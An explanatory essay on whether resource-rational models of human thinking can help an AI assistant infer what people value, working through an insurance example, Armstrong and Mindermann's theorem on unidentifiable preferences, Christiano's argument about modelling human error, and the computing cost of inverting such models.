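Ho and Griffiths want a human model to be accurate, and general enough to predict behaviour in situations nobody has studied. Expected utility theory is general because it predicts an action in any situation once a modeller knows what someone values, though people often act differently. A list of biases is more accurate but less general. They propose applying the method of expected utility theory to the choice of what to think about. Each step of thinking counts as an action with a penalty, and the modeller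 computes the best sequence of steps, including when to stop.

In one study, people chose among three snacks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The model treats each moment of looking as a noisy reading of how much the person likes that snack. After each reading, the person can look again or stop and choose. The best policy for this problem predicts which snacks people look at and in what order. It also explains why people look longer at the snacks they like, since they might choose those.

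For reward inference, the case for replacing the catalog rests on four claims:

- One principle yields many biases. Lieder and Griffiths credit it with explaining even hyperbolic discounting, which modellers usually write in by hand.
- The principle gives predictions for tasks that have no catalog entry.
- It narrows the set of possible human models, because it admits only strategies that use the person's time well.
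- It separates errors due to haste from values, because the value of a result and the cost of thinking are different terms in the formula.

### How much the principle pins down

The usual objection to the claim that resource rationality unifies the biases is that a single principle can still require a different model for each bias. One reply is that a catalog isn't unified either, and that modellers can at least use the principle to work out how to model the next bias.

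The principle has had mixed success in predicting behaviour in new situations. Researchers used it to find a previously undescribed heuristic for choosing between bets, and people then used that heuristic where it was the best one. But the principle also suggests that people should get more questions right when a month's income depends on the answer, and the students in Nairobi mostly didn't. That result is consistent with the theory if the students lacked the right method, but a modeller would then have to know which methods each person has before predicting what they will do.

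So far, parameter counts don't support the claim that the principle narrows the options. Chan and colleagues' catalog covers seven biases with about one parameter each. The four accounts derived from the principle, which cover anchoring, extreme events, probability judgment and imprecise amounts, have eleven main parameters in total. That total would fall if one person's parameter values carried over between tasks, but nobody has shown that they do.

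Modellers may also revise the assumed limits after seeing the data. Lieder and Griffiths therefore recommend judging a model with fitted limits by its predictions for phenomena it wasn't designed to capture. Reward inference adds another reason for this test, because errors in the assumed limits will produce compensating errors in the inferred values.

### One insurance purchase, four readings

The claim about haste and values matters most for reward inference. In the earlier example, a woman has a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars and can buy insurance for 30. Suppose a learner watches her make this choice many times, always in a hurry, and she buys half the time.

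A Boltzmann learner that assumes she uses the stated probability can explain this in two ways. Either $\beta$ is zero and she picks at random, or the two options are equally good for her. In the second case, a 1 percent chance of the loss must be as bad for her as paying 30 dollars, so losing 1,000 dollars must feel like losing 3,000.

A catalog learner can use prospect theory's formula for losses, which gives a 1 percent chance a weight of about 4 percent. If she values money linearly, the loss then feels like 30 dollars divided by the unrounded weight, or about 760 dollars. With prospect theory's curved values, it feels like about 1,170 dollars. Both figures are fairly close to the face amount.

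A resource-rational learner can use utility-weighted sampling. Under this model, someone who values money linearly and simulates a single outcome imagines the loss half the time, and she buys insurance when she does.

| Learner | Explanation | Purchases at 30 dollars with time for five simulations | What an assistant does if a policy costs 20 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | She picks at random | 50% | Has only its prior to go on |
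| Boltzmann | The loss feels like 3,000 dollars | 50% | Buys |
| Catalog | She overweights the 1 percent chance | 50% | Declines |
| Resource-rational | She simulates one outcome | 19% | Declines |

The last column shows whether an assistant would buy the insurance for her, using the inferred values and the true probability. If the loss really feels like 1,000 dollars to her, the assistant that buys at 20 dollars costs her an average of 10 dollars each time. If it feels like 3,000 because she would miss the rent, the two assistants that decline leave her worse off by the same amount.

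The catalog and the resource-rational model give the same advice for this one decision, so the simpler catalog is good enough. They differ when the price changes. Suppose the policy costs 5 dollars and she is still in a hurry. Her single simulation shows either a loss of 1,000 dollars, which makes any such policy look cheap, or no loss, which makes every policy look like a waste. She therefore still buys half of the time, but the catalog learner predicted that she would buy more often. If it fits the new choices separately, with linear values, it estimates that the loss feels like only 126 dollars to her. Its assistant would then turn down a 2-dollar policy that is worth 10 dollars.

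An assistant with the resource-rational model would buy the 5-dollar policy for her. It would also have a reason to ask her again about the 30-dollar policy when she isn't rushed, because the model predicts that with more time she will buy that policy less often and the 5-dollar policy more often. The other three readings, with their parameters held fixed, predict no change with time.

A modeller could repair the Boltzmann model by assuming linear values and letting $\beta$ grow as the buyer gets more time. With more time, her purchases would then also fall at the high price and rise at the low one. This is sensible and may be enough for many purposes. But it relies on the resource-rational idea that thinking reduces error, and someone still has to measure how fast $\beta$ grows in each task.

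### What the purchases leave open

The resource-rational reading assumes linear values. Someone who simulates a single outcome imagines the loss half of the time, whatever its size, and buys whenever the imagined loss exceeds the price. Buying half of the time is therefore compatible with any felt loss above 30 dollars. The learner can infer that she was hasty, but almost nothing about what she values.

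Seeing her choose without hurry would help the learner. Suppose the learner knows from another task that she has time for five simulations, and her purchases do fall to 19 percent. Under utility-weighted sampling, the loss must then feel to her like a loss of between about 770 and 2,010 dollars. If it felt like 3,000 dollars, she would still buy half of the time. So the model can separate haste from values, but only if the learner has choices made under different amounts of time and an independent estimate of how much she thinks.

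The result also depends on the version of the theory. If there is no noise in how she represents value, Lieder and colleagues' published rule for comparing two options predicts that, with a felt loss of 1,000 dollars and one simulation, she buys 25 percent of the time, not 50. To explain a rate of 50 percent, a learner using this rule must infer a felt loss of exactly 3,000 dollars, as the Boltzmann learner did. Two versions of one resource-rational model that differ in a single simplification therefore lead to estimates of the felt loss that differ by a factor of three, and to opposite advice about the 20-dollar policy.

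### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The difficulty is more general than this example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair is compatible with the person if $p(R)$ gives the observed behaviour. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help.

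Every reward is compatible with the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Combined with a result by Everitt and colleagues, this means that whatever an assistant does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

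- The person values nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do in each situation.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

The proof is short. Take any compatible pair, including the true one, and run it to get the behaviour. Then wrap the behaviour in one of the absurd pairs. Each step adds only a little code, so for some small constant $c$

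$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program. Swapping the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds hardly any code. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

This holds for programming languages that can express the wrapping steps briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that the true pair has to contain the exact size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people would pay for chocolate than what they would pay for wine. Resource rationality could weaken this argument. If the difference follows from how uncertain people are about the value of each product, the true pair doesn't have to store it separately. But the inequality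 would still hold, so the true pair could at best match the absurd ones in simplicity.

### Whether resource rationality supplies the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner, which it can't get from behaviour. They doubt that resource rationality would work in practice as a source of these assumptions. They also show that penalising explanations for their running time doesn't avoid the theorem. But that penalty applies to the learner's description of the person, while resource rationality is a claim about how the person uses her own time.

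Assuming that a person is resource-rational does exclude some of the absurd pairs. Someone who values nothing has no reason to think, so if the woman spends ten seconds on a choice she could make in one, she must care about something. If she hated everything she does, almost any other choice would be better for her, and a resource-rational person would choose differently.

Both arguments assume that she could have run a different program. If a modeller claims that her brain can execute only one heuristic, that heuristic is optimal for every reward, which makes the model equivalent to the planner that ignores its input. It also remains possible that she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does, because her behaviour would then be optimal and take very little thought. To exclude this explanation, the learner has to assume that people value outcomes such as money and health,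 and don't value buying insurance on some occasions and refusing it on others for its own sake.

Lieder and Griffiths claim in their reply to critics that assuming bounded optimality makes it possible to identify a person's strategy and mental limits at the same time. This is plausible in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the goal by paying participants for points. In reward inference the goal is unknown too. Optimality then relates three unknowns (goal, limits and strategy), and the learner still has to find either the goal or the limits in some other way.

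So with resource rationality, researchers make much of the missing assumption when they choose which mental operations a person can use and what resources each one uses. This is still an improvement, because they can, at least in principle, time a mental operation or measure someone's memory, whereas nobody can directly measure whether a catalog lists the right errors.

Evidence about how a person thinks can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand against Bob, whose confidence suggests that his is even stronger. She calls. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged his hand from his behaviour. These opposite goals could both explain her call. If we could see that her calculation used only the cards, she would seem to want the money. Eye movements and response times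 provide a little of this kind of evidence, and resource-rational models predict both. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that such evidence helps only if the parts of the calculation mean what they seem to mean, which is harder to establish in a brain than in a computer program.

### Why a better prediction isn't enough

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even then, he writes, nobody knows how to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

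Christiano argues that an assistant that only has to match a human expert can copy the expert, and a more accurate model makes a better copy. To do better than the expert, the assistant has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard. A model of mistakes identifies those parts, which is why he calls it "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He expects a good model of human error to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

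Resource rationality partly answers him by defining a mistake as the difference between what a person achieved and what she could have achieved, by her own values, with more thought. The assistant can then improve on her decisions by keeping her values and running more simulations.

The answer is only partial because it isn't obvious whose values the shortcuts serve. Christiano thinks that if the human brain optimises anything, it is most likely reproductive success. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same objection to resource rationality, since people's goals differ from what evolution selects for. Lieder and Griffiths allow learning to shape heuristics too, which brings the heuristics closer to what the person cares about, but some of evolution's influence probably remains. For example, someone walking in the woods may keep imagining an attack because her ancestors needed to. A learner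 that assumes utility-weighted sampling would infer from how often she has these thoughts that a lot is at stake for her, when she may consider the danger trivial.

### Biases that more thought wouldn't remove

Some biases may have little to do with limited computation. In motivated reasoning, people reach the conclusion they want to reach. A homeowner may avoid the unpleasant thought of a fire, decide that fires happen to careless people, and decline insurance. With more time to think, she might only find more reasons to decline. A learner that attributes every error to haste would wrongly predict that more time would improve her decision. When she still declines, it might infer that she places little value on her house.

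Lieder and Griffiths cite work that derives wishful thinking from resource rationality, so the boundary isn't settled. A modeller could also include the comfort of a pleasant belief in what the homeowner values, which would make her reasoning optimal again. But an assistant would then have to decide whether to protect her comfort or her house, and the derivation doesn't help with that decision.

People also depart from the standard model for good reasons. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people trained a computer agent by giving it rewards. They rewarded a beginner highly for a moderately good move, but gave an expert a low or even negative reward for the same move, because they were teaching and used rewards to signal progress. A learner that treats such feedback as a hasty estimate of the move's quality will misread it, even if it models the haste accurately.

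Other people do worse than the best strategy they could have used. The Nairobi students appear to have stopped thinking when another minute was worth about 50 times their usual hourly rate, if the extra thought would have helped. A learner that assumes optimal stopping would have to infer that they hated thinking 50 times as much as working, or cared very little about a month's income. Lieder and Griffiths are also sympathetic to commentators' suggestion that mood disorders may be systematic deviations from resource rationality. A learner that assumes everyone is resource-rational would mistake such a disorder for unusual preferences.

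### A resource-rational core with measured departures

These cases suggest a mixed model that starts from the resource-rational strategy and adds terms for how a particular person departs from it. Banerjee and colleagues built one for attention by adding weights for habits to the value of a simplified picture of the road.

Adding terms freely would bring back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because with enough terms any reward fits any behaviour. The learner therefore needs to measure departures from the core model where the reward is already known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman first plays an insurance game for points with a fixed cash value. With time for five simulations, the core model predicts that she buys the overpriced policy 19 percent of the time, but she actually does so 30 percent of the time. If cash is all she cares about in the game, the extra 11 percentage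 points are a departure from the model and not a preference. If she later buys real insurance at the same odds and relative price, a rate of 30 percent gives no reason to think that the loss feels worse to her than its face amount, while a rate of 60 percent gives some reason to think so.

This works only if her departure is the same in the game and in life. People's biases on different tasks correlate only weakly, which is a reason to doubt that it is, so the learner should measure departures on tasks similar to the ones it will interpret.

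A mixed model still contains a catalog of biases, though possibly a shorter one. Its resource-rational core would account for the biases that shrink when people have more time to think, and the catalog would keep the rest. Nobody has yet counted how many biases this would remove from the catalog.

### Finding the departures with a learned model

A network trained on enough behaviour may predict people better than any derived model, as Centaur did in almost every experiment its makers tried. The advantage depends on the amount of data. Ho and Griffiths recount that models by psychologists and economists beat standard machine learning in a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, but fairly generic machine learning won a later competition with 210 pairs.

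Christiano's objection applies fully to such a network. It can predict that the woman will buy the 30-dollar policy when she is in a hurry and decline it when she has a minute to think, but its predictions don't show which choice was the mistake. An assistant that copied them would repeat her hasty choices.

The network can still help to build the mixed model. Ho and Griffiths describe how Agrawal and colleagues used a network to find what a simpler model was missing. Their data came from the Moral Machine, which collected more than 10 million judgments about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. Wherever the network predicted better, they looked for the feature that the simple model lacked and added it, until both models predicted about equally well. If the simple model were a resource-rational core, the same procedure would produce a list of ways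 people depart from it. Someone would still have to interpret each departure. If people spare one group of pedestrians more often than the core predicts, that could be a bias or a moral conviction, and adding it to the model would improve accuracy by the same amount either way.

### The computing cost of running the model backwards

Inverting a resource-rational model means solving one optimisation problem inside another. For each candidate reward, the learner has to work out how a person with that reward would best use her thinking time, which requires knowing how good each resulting plan would be.

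In the attention model, the number of planning problems doubles with each added object. A driver who faces ten objects has 1,024 possible simplified pictures, since she can include or omit each object. A learner that compares 100 rewards has to find the best plan for each combination of reward and picture, which makes 102,400 planning problems. A learner that assumes the driver sees everything has to solve only 100. With twenty objects, a learner using the attention model has to solve more than 100 million.

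Banerjee and colleagues avoided most of this work by reusing one trained driving network, but they already knew the reward. To infer an unknown reward, they would need either a network that can drive well for any reward the learner might consider or a new network for each reward.

Inference takes much less computation where someone has already solved the inner problem analytically. Utility-weighted sampling is a one-line formula that takes hardly more computation than prospect theory. No such formula exists for long sequences of actions, such as driving, so the learner has to approximate. A network that approximates the best plan makes errors of its own, which the learner may then attribute to the person.
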